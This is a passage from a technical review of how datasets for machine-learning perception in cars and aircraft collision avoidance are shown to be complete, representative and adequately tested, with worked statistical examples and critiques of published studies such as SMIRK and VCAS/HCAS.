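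- **Convex hull.** This measures the whole region enclosed by the samples. Two images, at 5 and 80 metres, give 94% coverage even though there is nothing between them.
- **Spheres around samples.** This counts everything within a chosen radius of each sample. Ten images at 40 metres, each with a radius of 10 metres, give 250% if the overlaps count ten times.
- **Density estimation.** This estimates how closely packed the samples are at each point, so it can reveal the gap in the middle. Hirschle and colleagues found it the most promising for spaces with many dimensions.

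A more serious problem with embeddings is that inputs with different meanings can end up close together inside a network, as Stefani and colleagues warn. If a detector cannot tell a snow-covered stop sign from a blank disc, the two may have almost the same embedding. A dataset with many blank discs will then make that region look well covered, even if it has few snow-covered signs. The coverage measure may therefore fail on the same inputs as the model. It can also change whenever the team retrains the model, even if the dataset stays the same.

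*Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (2023) reports that metric learning, which trains a model to place similar items close together, helps coverage measures predict classification errors. This gives some support for using learned similarity alongside listed conditions, but not in place of them.

To check whether such a measure tracks failures in its own model, a team could sort 2,000 held-out images by how dense the training data is around them. If the detector misses 12% of signs in the sparsest tenth and 3% in the rest, the measure is a useful guide to what to collect next. If it misses 3% in both, the measure does not track the detector's failures, and the team has no reason to include it in its assurance argument.

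### Conditions that nobody listed

The most basic objection is that some dangerous conditions may not be on anyone's list. Suppose the flashing blue lights of an ambulance make the detector miss stop signs at night. Images with blue lights would belong to the existing cell for clear, dark nights, and that cell can be full without containing any of them, so the gap would not show up as an empty cell.

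Engineers have several ways to find such conditions, all of which are partial.

**Incident data.** Abbaspour and colleagues describe a loop in which developers flag a deployed model's mistakes, correct the labels and retrain the model. They also mention Adver-City, a simulated dataset that recreates dangerous road layouts from real accident reports and adds glare and heavy fog. Incidents reveal conditions no one thought of, but only after a car has encountered them. A missed stop sign may also go unrecorded if nothing else in the car detected the sign and no other vehicle was crossing.

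Hawkins's team asked experts which combinations are hardest for human drivers and for earlier automated systems. This takes little effort and can be done before the car is on the road. But a network can fail on images that people find easy, so experts also need to see examples of the model's errors.

Salay and Czarnecki suggest searching for failures by simulating rare events and by using generative models to create images near the boundary of a class, where a small change alters the classification. They also describe a proposal to run two different automated driving systems in the same car and record when the systems disagree. This can reveal a new condition that nobody has named in advance, but not one that makes both systems fail in the same way.

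**Checking the list against ordinary driving.** *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two kinds of coverage that de Gelder and colleagues introduced. One measures how much of the ODD the recorded data cover, and the other measures how much of the recorded driving fits the categories on the list. Reviewers could measure the second kind by watching randomly chosen approaches to stop signs and noting anything the list does not describe.

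These reviews can also give a rough estimate of how often new conditions will appear. The Good–Turing method from statistics estimates the chance that the next observation will include a new condition by dividing the number of conditions seen exactly once by the number of observations. If reviewers watch 1,000 approaches and 12 unusual conditions each appear once, about 1.2% of future approaches will involve a condition they have not yet seen. If the detector missed the sign on all of those approaches, those misses alone would be more than twice the illustrative budget of 0.5% per sign. Most new conditions are probably harmless, but the team would need evidence for that.

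Salay and Czarnecki propose arguing that nearly all safety-relevant cases are either in the data or similar enough to be labelled automatically, such as a known scene with added snow. The car could also use a novelty detector to recognise unfamiliar inputs, and then fall back to a safe action. But the detector compares new images with familiar ones, so if the ambulance's lights barely change the features it compares, it will treat the image as an ordinary clear night.

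## Showing that a dataset is balanced or representative

A dataset can contain every condition on the team's list and still have far too many images of one and too few of another. Conditions are rarely equally common in operation, so balance and representativeness usually conflict, as in the earlier set of 120 stop-sign images. The team has to decide which property each dataset needs.

### Which dataset needs which property

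Training data often need extra rare cases, since training otherwise favours common ones. But an estimate of how often the detector will fail in service needs results that reflect how often each kind of case occurs there.

| Purpose | Suitable proportions |
|---|---|
| Training a model | Extra rare and dangerous cases |
| Checking each condition separately | Enough items in every condition, whatever its share of driving |
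| Looking for failures | Mostly difficult cases |
| Estimating the failure rate in service | Operational proportions, or known proportions that the team can reweight |

Verification data in AMLAS focus on challenging conditions, so they are usually neither balanced nor representative. Hawkins and colleagues also distinguish balance between classes from balance between features. For example, a dataset with equal numbers of each traffic sign could still show stop signs only in daylight.

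The word "representative" can cause confusion. *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) reports interviews with 16 practitioners, nine of whom worked on cars and other safety-critical AI. The practitioners judged representativeness by whether the data covered the situations in which the system must behave safely. That is closer to completeness, so a supplier and a car maker could agree on "representative data" and expect different things.

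Using a balanced test to predict performance in service can be badly misleading. If r is recall, f is the false-positive rate and s is the share of inputs that are positive, then

precision = r × s / (r × s + f × (1 − s)).

A model with a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1% has a precision of about 99% on a test set that is half positive. If only one input in a hundred is positive in service, its precision there would be about 49%, so about half of its detections would be false.

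Balanced training data can also distort confidence scores. Suppose a model is trained on equal numbers of positive and negative examples, and on balanced data 90% of the detections it scores at 0.9 are correct. If 1% of inputs in service are positive, the odds that such a detection is correct fall by a factor of 99, from 9 to 1 in favour to 11 to 1 against, which is a probability of about 8%. Developers can use this calculation to correct the scores if they know the share of positive inputs in service and the examples in each class look the same in service as in training.

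### Reweighting a balanced test

A team does not need a representative test set to estimate the overall error rate. It can measure the rate in each condition and weight the results:

overall error rate = sum of (share of the condition in operation × error rate in that condition).

For example, a team might test a detector on 900 signs, with 300 in each type of weather:

| Weather | Share in operation | Signs missed | Miss rate |
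|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 70% | 3 of 300 | 1% |
| Rain | 20% | 9 of 300 | 3% |
| Fog | 10% | 60 of 300 | 20% |

The detector missed 8% of the signs in the test. After reweighting, the expected miss rate in service is 0.7% + 0.6% + 2% = 3.3%. The standard error of this estimate is about 0.50 percentage points, slightly lower than the 0.57 from a test of 900 signs in operational proportions, because the balanced test has more images of fog, where the result is least certain. The extra fog images also make the estimate for fog much more precise.

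Reweighting works only if the operational shares are correct and the images within each condition are typical of it. If all 300 foggy images show light fog, no weight on fog can correct for that. Reweighting also cannot make up for a condition with no data.

Gopinath and colleagues interviewed a product owner who described such a gap in crash records. The most severe crashes destroy the hardware that records them, so a team with data on 10,000 crashes may lack "the 10% most important crashes", which account for 95% of fatal accidents. This is one person's account and the figures may be rough, but it shows that a log of real driving may not be a good source for the operational shares. The team would have to get the missing shares from another source, such as police records.

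### Measuring the distance from a target

To show that a dataset is representative, a team needs a target distribution to compare it with. The ODD does not normally provide one, since it may permit fog without specifying how common fog is. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares data with the target operational domain, which is the real-world conditions within the ODD that the system may encounter. Weather archives and traffic surveys can help estimate how common these conditions are.

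There are several ways to measure the difference. Let pᵢ be the target share of condition i, qᵢ its share in the dataset, and n the number of items.

- **Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:** D = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)
- **Chi-squared statistic:** χ² = Σ (n qᵢ − n pᵢ)² / (n pᵢ)
- **Cramér's V:** V = √(χ² / n), when comparing one dataset with a target

All three are zero if the shares match exactly. Suppose the target is 70% clear, 20% rain and 10% fog, but the dataset has 85%, 13% and 2%:

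| | Clear | Rain | Fog | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to D | −0.136 | 0.086 | 0.161 | 0.11 |
| Contribution to χ² with 1,000 images | 32 | 24.5 | 64 | 121 |

The divergence is about 0.11 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. It depends on the order of the comparison, and swapping the target and the dataset gives 0.077. With the target first, the divergence is infinite if the dataset has no images of a condition that the target includes.

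The chi-squared test measures how surprising the dataset would be if its images were independent samples from the target. With three conditions, a χ² value above 5.99 would then occur less than 5% of the time, so 121 is strong evidence of a mismatch. With only 40 images in the same proportions, however, χ² is about 4.8 and the dataset passes.

Its share of fog is still a fifth of what it should be. A non-significant result means only that the sample gave too little evidence of a difference, as small samples often do. If a team repeatedly drew 40 images from a source with the 85/13/2 mix, the test would reject only about four samples in ten. The test is also unreliable at this size, because the usual rule is to expect at least five items in every condition and the target implies only four foggy images. If passing the test were the requirement, a team could meet it by collecting less data.

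The test has the opposite problem with very large datasets. A million images in the proportions 70.2%, 19.9% and 9.9% give a χ² of about 21, so the test rejects a dataset that is close enough for almost any purpose. Cramér's V avoids this because it doesn't grow with the number of images. It is 0.35 for the 85/13/2 dataset at either size.

#### Choosing a threshold

None of these measures takes into account which mismatch is dangerous. A dataset with 84% clear images, 6% rain and 10% fog also has a divergence of about 0.11 from the target. With the detector's miss rates of 1%, 3% and 20%, the two datasets would give very different estimates:

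| Proportions (clear/rain/fog) | Divergence from target | Estimated miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 70/20/10 (target) | 0 | 3.3% |
| 84/6/10 | 0.11 | 3.0% |
| 85/13/2 | 0.11 | 1.6% |

The lack of rain barely affects the estimated miss rate, but the lack of fog halves it. The threshold should therefore come from the safety analysis. If the team can tolerate an error of 0.2 percentage points in the estimate, and each percentage point of driving wrongly counted as clear instead of foggy changes it by 0.19 points, the share of foggy driving must be correct to within about one percentage point. This limit is easier to defend than a general limit on divergence.

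### Applying the measures to aircraft collision avoidance

In their August 2026 study, Stefani and colleagues use these measures to assess data for two neural networks that help aircraft avoid collisions. One is VCAS, the VerticalCAS system described earlier, and the other is HCAS, which advises pilots to turn. The data again consist of 1.97 million rows from earlier simulations.

#### Target distributions

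Under this method, engineers base the target for each input on real-world data if they have them, otherwise on reference simulations, then on a physically reasonable assumption, and finally on expert knowledge or existing standards. If none is available, they mark the target as undefined. They record the source in every case.

All the targets in the case study are assumptions. Stefani and colleagues expect the aircraft's vertical rate to follow a normal distribution because extreme rates are rare. They expect the time to closest approach to be uniformly distributed because a simulation that records data at a fixed rate collects about the same number of rows for each second of the countdown. The data will almost certainly match this second target, since it follows from how the simulation records them.

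#### The representativeness step

Engineers divide each input's range into bins, usually 100, and first check that every bin contains at least one row. If so, they check that both D and V are within tolerance, for example "good" or better. On the proposed scale, D below 0.05 and V below 0.10 are excellent, and D below 0.15 and V below 0.20 are good. An input fails if D reaches 0.50 or V reaches 0.40.

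| Input | Target | Bins filled | D | V as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS: relative altitude | Normal | 89.65% | 1.04 (fail) | 0.17 (good) |
| VCAS: own vertical rate | Normal | 64.35% | 1.55 (fail) | 0.24 (moderate) |
| VCAS: time to closest approach | Uniform | 100% | 0.0002 (excellent) | 0.0013 (excellent) |
| HCAS: distance to other aircraft | Uniform | 100% | 0.024 (excellent) | 0.021 (excellent) |
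| HCAS: bearing | Uniform | 99.41% | 1.12 (fail) | 0.28 (moderate) |
| HCAS: relative heading | Uniform | 95.29% | 1.16 (fail) | 0.56 (fail) |
| HCAS: other aircraft's speed | Uniform | 100% | 0.044 (excellent) | 0.020 (excellent) |
| HCAS: time to closest approach | Uniform | 100% | 0.0019 (excellent) | 0.0060 (excellent) |

Half of the eight inputs pass. Relative altitude shows why filling the bins is not enough. The data reach almost 90% of the bins, but most rows lie within 500 feet of zero, while the target distribution extends 2,800 feet in each direction. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that the target may be the problem, since real encounters tend to involve small altitude differences.

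They also calculated χ² but rejected it as a criterion, because even the time to closest approach failed the test, though it matches its target almost perfectly. They attribute this to the size of the dataset. Successive rows from one encounter are also not independent, so the test would be unreliable even with fewer rows.

#### A probable error in Cramér's V

The published values of V look too small. For the VCAS time to closest approach, V is 0.0013. Since χ² = V² × n, χ² would be about 3 even if n included all 1.97 million rows. The 5% critical value with 100 bins is 123, so this input would easily pass the test, but Stefani and colleagues say it failed overwhelmingly.

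For small differences, V² should also be about twice D. The HCAS time to closest approach has a D of 0.0019, which implies a V of about 0.06, ten times the published value. With 100 bins, dividing χ² by the number of bins minus one, as well as by n, would produce this error, because it reduces V by a factor of √99, or about 10.

If that is what happened, all four inputs that fail on D would also fail on V by a wide margin, with values from about 1.7 to 5.5. The HCAS distance would be about 0.21, which rates as "moderate" instead of "excellent". Stefani and colleagues attribute the disagreement between the measures to empty bins, which they say inflate D. But D counts an empty bin as a share of one in a million, so a single empty bin out of 100 adds only about 0.09. Empty bins therefore cannot explain a D of 1.12 for the bearing, which has data in over 99% of its bins.

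#### The completeness step

Once the data are representative, engineers check whether they cover the combinations of inputs. If some combinations are missing, they add data and start again from the representativeness step. The August study describes the combination check but does not carry it out. The companion study by Stefani and colleagues carried it out for VCAS and found data in only 2.6% of the relevant condition cells. The two studies' results do not form a single assessment because the companion study used different input ranges, with altitudes up to 1,500 feet instead of 2,800.

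The loop may also be hard to finish, because filling empty cells changes the proportions. In the companion study, one row for each of the 74,415 empty cells would make up only about 4% of the enlarged dataset. With 300 rows for each, the data could support a claim that the error rate is below 1% in every cell, if the rows were independent and produced no errors. But that would add 22 million rows to the existing 2 million, and the dataset would then be close to balanced across cells and no longer representative. Using separate datasets for the two steps, or reweighting the results, would avoid this conflict.

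The representativeness step also examines each input separately, so it cannot detect combinations of inputs that occur in the wrong proportions. The scale for D and V has a weakness similar to that of any general threshold. The 85/13/2 weather dataset is "good" on D and "poor" on V, but neither rating shows whether a fifth of the expected fog is acceptable. Stefani and colleagues say that the limits must reflect how much each input matters to safety before the method can support certification.

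### When the target is uncertain

Before a car enters service, its makers may have only a small sample of the conditions it will meet. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues handle this by combining the sample with prior assumptions about the operational shares. They give the assumptions a weight w, as if they came from w earlier observations:

estimated share = (w × assumed share + observed count) / (w + number of observations).

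Nobody knows exactly how much weight to give the assumptions, so the method uses a range of weights. Each weight gives a different estimate of the target, and so a different distance from the dataset, which makes the result an interval instead of a single number.

For example, suppose a team assumes 70% clear weather, 20% rain and 10% fog, but its 50 observations include 40 clear, 8 rainy and 2 foggy. If the team gives its assumed shares the weight of 5 to 20 observations, the estimated share of fog ranges from 4.5% to 5.7%. The team can then compare the estimated shares with those in the dataset, which is 85% clear, 13% rainy and 2% foggy. The total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares, ranges from 0.059 to 0.079. With 5,000 observations in the same proportions, both ends of that range would be about 0.050, because the assumptions would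 hardly matter.

This interval reflects only uncertainty about the weight. Two foggy observations out of 50 are consistent with a true share of about 0.5% to 14%, so the real uncertainty is much greater. The method's full probability distribution includes this sampling uncertainty, but the distances in the published example are calculated only from average estimates.

In that example, weather, road, time of day, traffic and speed each have two values, which gives 32 combinations. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues generated a suite of 1,600 scenarios that deliberately included difficult conditions more often, with a multiplier of 1.4 for adverse weather and 1.25 for night. With weights from 5 to 20, the total variation distance was between 0.0011 and 0.0045. They conclude that the suite is highly representative, with a mismatch below 0.5%.

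This is hard to reconcile with the deliberate oversampling. The published probabilities imply that adverse weather makes up 30% of the assumed operation but about 38% of the suite. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any group of conditions, so the suite's distance from the assumed operation must be at least 0.08.

This is probably because the suite's own 1,600 scenarios also served as the observations of real operation. The paper gives no separate operational counts, and the distance grows almost exactly in proportion to the weight on the assumptions, as it would if the suite were compared mostly with itself. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues list dependence between the two sources as future work. The method is still useful, but a team needs operational observations that were not used to build the dataset.

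### Whether the evidence satisfies DR4

DR4 requires an equal number of samples for each road sign in the UK's 2016 regulations. Hawkins found too few images of signs that warn of particular types of wildlife, and more images of speed restriction signs than necessary. The team merged the wildlife signs into one class and removed some of the speed restriction images.

Merging makes the class counts equal by redefining the classes, but DR4 refers to each sign in the regulations, and the individual wildlife signs are as rare as before. Suppose the merged class has 1,200 images, of which 1,150 show deer signs, 40 show wild horse signs and 10 show toad signs. A model could miss every toad sign and still find over 99% of the signs in the class.

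The merger may be reasonable, because the car doesn't need to tell these signs apart if it should respond to all of them in the same way. In that case, the team should change DR4 to require equal numbers for each group of signs that calls for the same response, and ask the system engineers to confirm the groups. The assurance argument would then justify changing the requirement instead of giving evidence that the original one was met.

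The dataset could not satisfy DR4 in any case. It has 43 classes, and the UK regulations define far more signs than that, so many signs must have no images.

Removing speed signs brings the counts closer together but discards information. In *Reduced-order modeling and classification of hydrodynamic pattern formation in gravure printing* (2025), researchers removed images of printed patterns from the larger of three classes until all three were the same size. Recall for one class rose by about 4% but fell slightly for the other two, and the lowest test error rose by about 2 percentage points to 4.6%. The researchers also balanced the test data, so some of the increase in error may come from the new mix of test images. Developers can often avoid discarding images by giving errors on rare classes more weight during training.

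*Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (2026), on predicting the severity of crash injuries, warns that adding copies or synthetic variants of rare images can increase the number of rare samples without improving how well they represent the rare class.

Equal numbers are also a questionable goal for this detector. Splitting 52,000 images equally among the 43 classes would give each about 1,200. But a missed stop sign can cause a collision at a junction, while a missed wildlife sign usually matters much less, so the safety analysis would probably justify more images of stop signs. A better DR4 would apply only to the development data and set a minimum number of images for each sign, based on the consequences of missing it and how hard it is to learn.

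## What test results show about the data

Model test results give only indirect evidence about a dataset, because they also depend on the network, the training and the requirement. Direct evidence comes from checking the images, labels and counts themselves.

### Dataset checks and model tests

Borg and colleagues ran both dataset checks and model tests for SMIRK, their simulated pedestrian braking system. The dataset checks run automatically on existing images and any new ones. They confirm that images have the camera's dimensions, that bounding boxes lie inside their images, and that pedestrians appear at a range of distances and in different parts of the picture. The team also keeps a colour histogram as a reference, so a batch of night images would stand out. The model tests then measure how often the detector finds the pedestrians.

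A dataset can pass its checks and still produce a poor detector. For example, 500 foggy images might satisfy the data requirement but be too few to learn from. A detector can also pass its test despite a gap in the training data. If temporary stop signs at roadworks are missing from both the training and test data, the test results will not show the gap.

### What a test outcome has to specify

According to Hawkins, ISO/PAS 8800 requires pass/fail criteria for every test case of an AI component. Skoglund and colleagues add that statistical tests should report metrics such as recall with the desired confidence interval. For the stop-sign detector, a complete test outcome might specify:

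| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Dataset | Verification data that the developers have not seen |
| Condition | Heavy fog in daylight, sign within 80 metres |
| Metric | Recall, on one random frame from each sign |
| Threshold | At least 95% |
| Confidence | 95% |
| Pass/fail rule | Pass if the detector misses at most one of 93 signs |

Without the last two parts, a team could report that the detector found 95 of 100 signs and claim a pass, but that result supports a recall of only about 90% at 95% confidence.

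### How many cases a test needs

The pass/fail rule should make it unlikely that a detector below the threshold passes. With no misses allowed, the zero-error bound gives 59 independent cases, because a detector with a recall of exactly 95% finds all 59 signs less than 5% of the time (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.049). If the rule allows one miss, the team has to add the chance of exactly one:

0.95ⁿ + n × 0.05 × 0.95ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05, which first holds at n = 93.

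A test that allows more misses needs more cases but is fairer to a good detector:

| Misses allowed | Cases needed | Chance of passing if true recall is 98% | If it is 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 30% | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 44% | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 55% | 87% |

The team has to choose a row before the test. If the team starts with 59 cases and extends the test to 93 after one miss and to 124 after a second, a detector with a recall of exactly 95% passes about 9% of the time instead of 5%.

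These numbers apply to a single condition. Testing stop signs with 59 images in each of the 1,728 condition cells would take 101,952 images, nearly twice as many as Hawkins has for all 43 classes of sign.

### Why video frames count for less than their number

Because misses in neighbouring frames are often related, a test on video has to discount its frames. A standard approximation for the number of independent cases is

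effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ),

where n is the number of frames, m is the number of frames per sign, and ρ is the correlation between misses of the same sign. Twenty approaches at 30 mph give 3,580 frames, or 179 per sign. If ρ is 0.1, they count for about 190 cases. If ρ is 0.5, they count for about 40, too few to show a recall of 95% even without a miss. The simplest solution is to use one random frame from each sign, as in the example outcome.

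SMIRK's verification data contain 202,712 images of pedestrians, but the images come from 1,848 scripted scenarios with only three characters. They provide a lot of evidence about how distance and walking direction affect the detector, but very little about how it handles people who look different from those three characters.

### Testing many conditions at once

Suppose a detector has 99% recall in every one of the 1,728 cells, and the team tests each cell with 59 images and allows no misses. About 770 cells will fail by chance. The team might then collect thousands of images for conditions the detector already handles well.

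The same test also produces false passes. If recall is just under 95% in 200 of the cells, about ten of them will pass. Retesting only the failed cells with new images reduces false alarms, but it nearly doubles the false passes because the inadequate cells that failed are retested too.

A stricter rule can keep the chance of even one false pass below 5%. Each cell then needs 204 images without a miss, or about 350,000 images in total, and a detector with a recall of 99% would fail 87% of the cells. A more practical approach is to reserve large samples for the few conditions rated most dangerous in the safety analysis, and look for patterns in the rest. If 90% of heavy-fog cells fail but only 40% of the others do, fog is probably a real problem.

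### Failures too rare to test for

In the case study by Shahbeigi and colleagues, the probability that a lane-keeping car leaves its safe area must be at most 10⁻⁸ per hour. Supporting that limit by testing alone would take about 300 million hours without a failure, the figure Braband and Schäbe also give for SIL 4. A thousand cars driving day and night would need 34 years to cover those hours. A single failure would raise the total to about 470 million hours. Strictly speaking, retraining the model would restart the count, because the new model may fail in different places.

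Engineers therefore divide the target among parts they can test. For example, the network in Pai's aircraft system is allowed to miss up to 10% of images, and testing it on 29 independent images without a miss is enough to support that figure.

However, the rest of the argument then depends on the channels failing independently. If two parallel channels each fail in one hour in 10,000 and their failures are independent, the probability that both fail in a given hour is 10⁻⁸. If 1% of one channel's failures coincide with a failure of the other, the probability is 10⁻⁶, a hundred times the limit. Measuring how often failures coincide would again take hundreds of millions of hours, so engineers have to use the design to argue that the failures are independent, for example by showing that the channels use different sensors and training data.

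Paterson and colleagues suggest adding formal verification, which can prove that small changes to a given image do not change the model's output. They acknowledge that current methods cannot handle networks as large as many used in industry. They also want monitoring in service, with a switch to another component or operating mode if the model stops meeting its requirements. These measures can reduce the risk, but they do not demonstrate a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour before the car goes on sale.

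### Keeping the verification data independent

Paterson and colleagues insist on independent verification to avoid data leakage, in which information about the test data reaches the model during development. A common cause is splitting video frames at random into training and test sets. If a dataset has ten frames of each sign and a random fifth go into the test set, almost every test frame has a near-copy in the training data.

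Near-copies of test images in the training data can turn a failure into a pass. Suppose a detector finds 99% of signs that have near-copies in the training data and 90% of new ones. If 60% of the test images have near-copies, the measured recall is 95.4%. Hawkins does not mention keeping images of the same sign together when setting aside the internal test data.

Borg and colleagues took several precautions against leakage. When they split the development data, they kept all frames from the same video together. They also used different characters in the development, internal test and verification data. Engineers from a company that had not developed the model led the verification.

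Picking the best of many models by their scores on the same test data also inflates the chosen model's score. If 50 models each have a true recall of 94% and their results on 500 signs are independent, the best will have a measured recall of about 96.4% on average. The real inflation is probably smaller, because models tested on the same images tend to make similar mistakes.

A team can plan for a limited number of attempts on the verification data. To allow five attempts with an overall 5% chance of a false pass, each attempt needs 90 cases without a miss instead of 59. This works only if the developers learn nothing except whether the model passed. Once they have seen the images it failed on, the next test needs new images.

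### SMIRK's results against its requirements

SMIRK has a pedestrian detector and a "safety cage", which uses a second network to reject objects that do not resemble the training images. The cage is there to stop the car braking for things that are not pedestrians. These are the verification results that Borg and colleagues report:

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with cage |
|---|---|---|---|
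| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The largest position error was 12.8 centimetres, within the limit of 50. The slowest image took 51.6 milliseconds to process, within the 100 milliseconds allowed by the required rate of 10 frames a second.

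Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, but their test allowed three times as many bad sequences as the written requirement does. Under the written limit, the detector fails the false-positive requirement without the safety cage and the sequence requirement with it, so neither version meets every requirement.

#### What the results by group reveal

The cage greatly reduced false positives, but it also rejected real pedestrians. Within 50 metres, misses rose from 165 to 2,927. Nearly all the extra misses involved one of the three characters, a male construction worker. The detector missed him in 54 images without the cage and 2,600 with it.

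If the construction worker appears in a third of the images taken within 50 metres, SMIRK missed him in about 8% of the images that show him, above the 7% limit. Borg and colleagues check the limits separately for children, whom they call the most troublesome group, but not for construction workers. The development data contain no construction workers, so the safety cage presumably treats him as unfamiliar. SMIRK also keeps rejecting any object it has rejected once, so it could keep rejecting a worker until the car hits him.

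SMIRK also did poorly on pedestrians at the edge of the image, missing 22% of them with the cage and 16% without it. Only 0.5% of the verification images show such pedestrians, so these misses barely affect the overall figures, but someone stepping into the road from the side may first appear at the edge of the image.

In 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians, SMIRK braked at the first opportunity every time. It avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres away. Even if the encounters were independent random samples, these results would support only the claim that SMIRK fails to brake in less than about 11% of encounters. Four of the encounters also used the construction worker, a character from the development data.

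### The stop-sign haze test

Hawkins adds artificial haze to images to test how much fog the sign detector can tolerate. The selected model keeps a mean average precision (mAP) of at least 0.9, the minimum set by MLR1, up to a haze level of 0.5. Paterson and colleagues present a similar plot as an illustration, so it is not evidence about a real detector.

The method comes from *DeepCert* (2021), which tests and formally verifies image classifiers under haze, blur and changes in contrast. For haze, it can prove that no image in the verification set changes class below a given level of haze. The proof covers only those images and the mathematical model of haze. It does not cover the position of the box, for which Paterson and colleagues would use another method.

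#### What a haze level of 0.5 means on the road

Neither publication links the haze scale to real fog. Paterson and colleagues argue only that the model is robust enough if a haze level of 0.5 is higher than any the car would meet in normal operation.

Contrast could provide a link. Assume that a haze level of 0.5 halves the contrast between a sign and its surroundings. In uniform fog, the share of contrast that remains at distance d is about e^(−3d/V), where V is the visibility, defined as the distance at which 5% remains. The equivalent haze level therefore depends on how far away the sign is:

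| Visibility | Haze level for a sign 80 m away | Distance at which the level reaches 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 350 m | 0.50 | 81 m |
| 200 m | 0.70 | 46 m |
| 80 m | 0.95 | 18 m |

On these assumptions, the detector could handle signs 80 metres away only when visibility is at least about 350 metres. With a visibility of 80 metres, it could handle signs only up to about 18 metres away, just enough distance for a car that has slowed to 20 mph and brakes gently. The team could check the conversion by photographing signs on days with measured visibility and finding the haze levels that produce the same miss rates.

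The plot also includes no human results, so it can't be used to compare the model with a competent driver, which is Hawkins's standard. If the artificial fog in the training images was made with the same formula as the haze in the test, the model may have learned to handle fog produced by that formula rather than real fog.

### Tracing a failed test to its cause

Under ISO/PAS 8800, as Skoglund and colleagues describe it, engineers look for the root cause of a failed test in the safety requirements, the datasets or the model design. For a detector that misses too many signs in fog, the main possibilities are:

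| Cause | Evidence that points to it |
|---|---|
| Label error | People re-examine the failed images and find that the detector was right |
| Missing condition | Adding foggy images helps much more than adding as many clear ones |
| Too few examples | The miss rate is still falling as the training set grows |
| Model capacity | The model also misses signs in its own training images |
| Unsuitable requirement | People cannot see the signs either, or the failure would not matter on the road |

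Failed images are worth checking first because this is quick and can rule out label errors and unsuitable requirements before anyone retrains a model. Borg and colleagues found examples of both in SMIRK. One correct-looking detection counted as false because the labelled box was much too large, probably due to a single stray pixel. Most of the false positives that remained with the cage were distant children whose boxes overlapped too little with the labels. Braking for them would have been right, so the problem was the overlap requirement, which more training images would not have fixed.

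#### Learning curves

A learning curve plots the miss rate against the number of training images. If a detector misses 16% of signs in fog after training on 500 foggy images, 12% after 1,000 and 9% after 2,000, each doubling removes about a quarter of the misses. If that continues, it will take about 8,000 images to reach 5%. A curve that has levelled off at 9% suggests that collecting more images of the same kind will not help.

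The test set and the mix of training images have to stay the same along a learning curve. *An Efficient and Generalizable Transfer Learning Method for Weather Condition Detection* (2025), on recognising snow on satellite dishes, keeps both the same in its first scenario. The training set grows from 64 to 80 images, with eight and then ten for each combination of conditions, and the test set is the same 120 images throughout. The second scenario adds wet dishes but also enlarges the test set to 180 images, so a change in score between the two scenarios could come from the wet dishes or from the larger test set.

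#### Retraining with a condition added or removed

To find out whether a missing condition caused a failure, a team can train several versions of the model that differ only in their data. These results are invented:

| Training images | Recall in clear weather | Recall in fog |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 clear | 97% | 80% |
| 12,000 clear | 97% | 81% |
| 10,000 clear and 2,000 foggy | 97% | 91% |

The second row shows that a larger dataset alone adds one point, so the other ten come from the fog. The remaining shortfall from 95% needs another explanation. Each row should be an average over several training runs, because random differences between runs can be as large as the effect.

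*Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) uses this kind of design to compare methods of generating bad-weather images. Every training set contains the same real clear-weather images, and each result is an average of five runs, reported separately for fog, rain, night and snow. One version trains on real images of all the conditions, which gives an upper limit. If that version failed a requirement, a lack of bad-weather images would not be the whole explanation. The paper also describes its unexpectedly high fog scores as an anomaly. A team would have to explain such a result before concluding that its fog data are good enough.

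*Beyond Clear Skies* (August 2026), a study of drone detection, controls for differences between scenes by testing detectors on identical synthetic scenes in clear and bad weather, so only the weather can account for a change in performance. All the bad-weather conditions made detection worse, mainly by causing missed drones rather than false detections. The study also trains detectors with and without synthetic bad-weather images and tests them on real ones, separating the effects of variety, dataset size and drone size.

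Adding the missing condition does not always help much. In *Enabling Federated Object Detection for Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a detector's accuracy for snow was 63.6% when the training and test conditions matched and 57.9% when they did not, so most of the errors had some other cause. *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix* (2025) added synthetic bad-weather images to the training data and narrowed one detector's performance gap between normal and bad weather, but not substantially. The synthetic images might have been too unlike real ones, or missing data might not have been the main problem. Only a comparison with real images could show which explanation is right.

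SMIRK's model could not tell pedestrians from simple shapes until Borg and colleagues added images of cylinders to the training data. This small addition made a large difference, as only 0.23% of the development images contain a cylinder. But the fix was narrow, because the model still mistook some cones, spheres and pyramids for pedestrians, and the team relied on the safety cage to reject them.

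#### Comparing results by condition

Test scores can differ between two conditions for reasons other than the conditions themselves. For example, if most of the rainy images were taken at night, a low score in rain may be due to darkness. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (October 2026), a study of laser-based car detection, excludes night scenes from its comparison of clear and rainy weather for this reason.

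Its other comparisons are harder to interpret. The study sorts detections into near and far by where the detector places the box, so a car that the detector misses completely belongs to neither group. The test of whether a threshold chosen on one dataset works on another also switches to a detector trained on the second dataset, so a failure could come from the new surroundings or the new detector.

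If the cause is in the requirement, the team has to take the requirement back to the system engineers. Hawkins gives the example of limiting how thick the fog can be when the car drives. The car would then need a way to measure the fog and a safe response when it gets too thick.

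## Whether met data requirements support a safety claim

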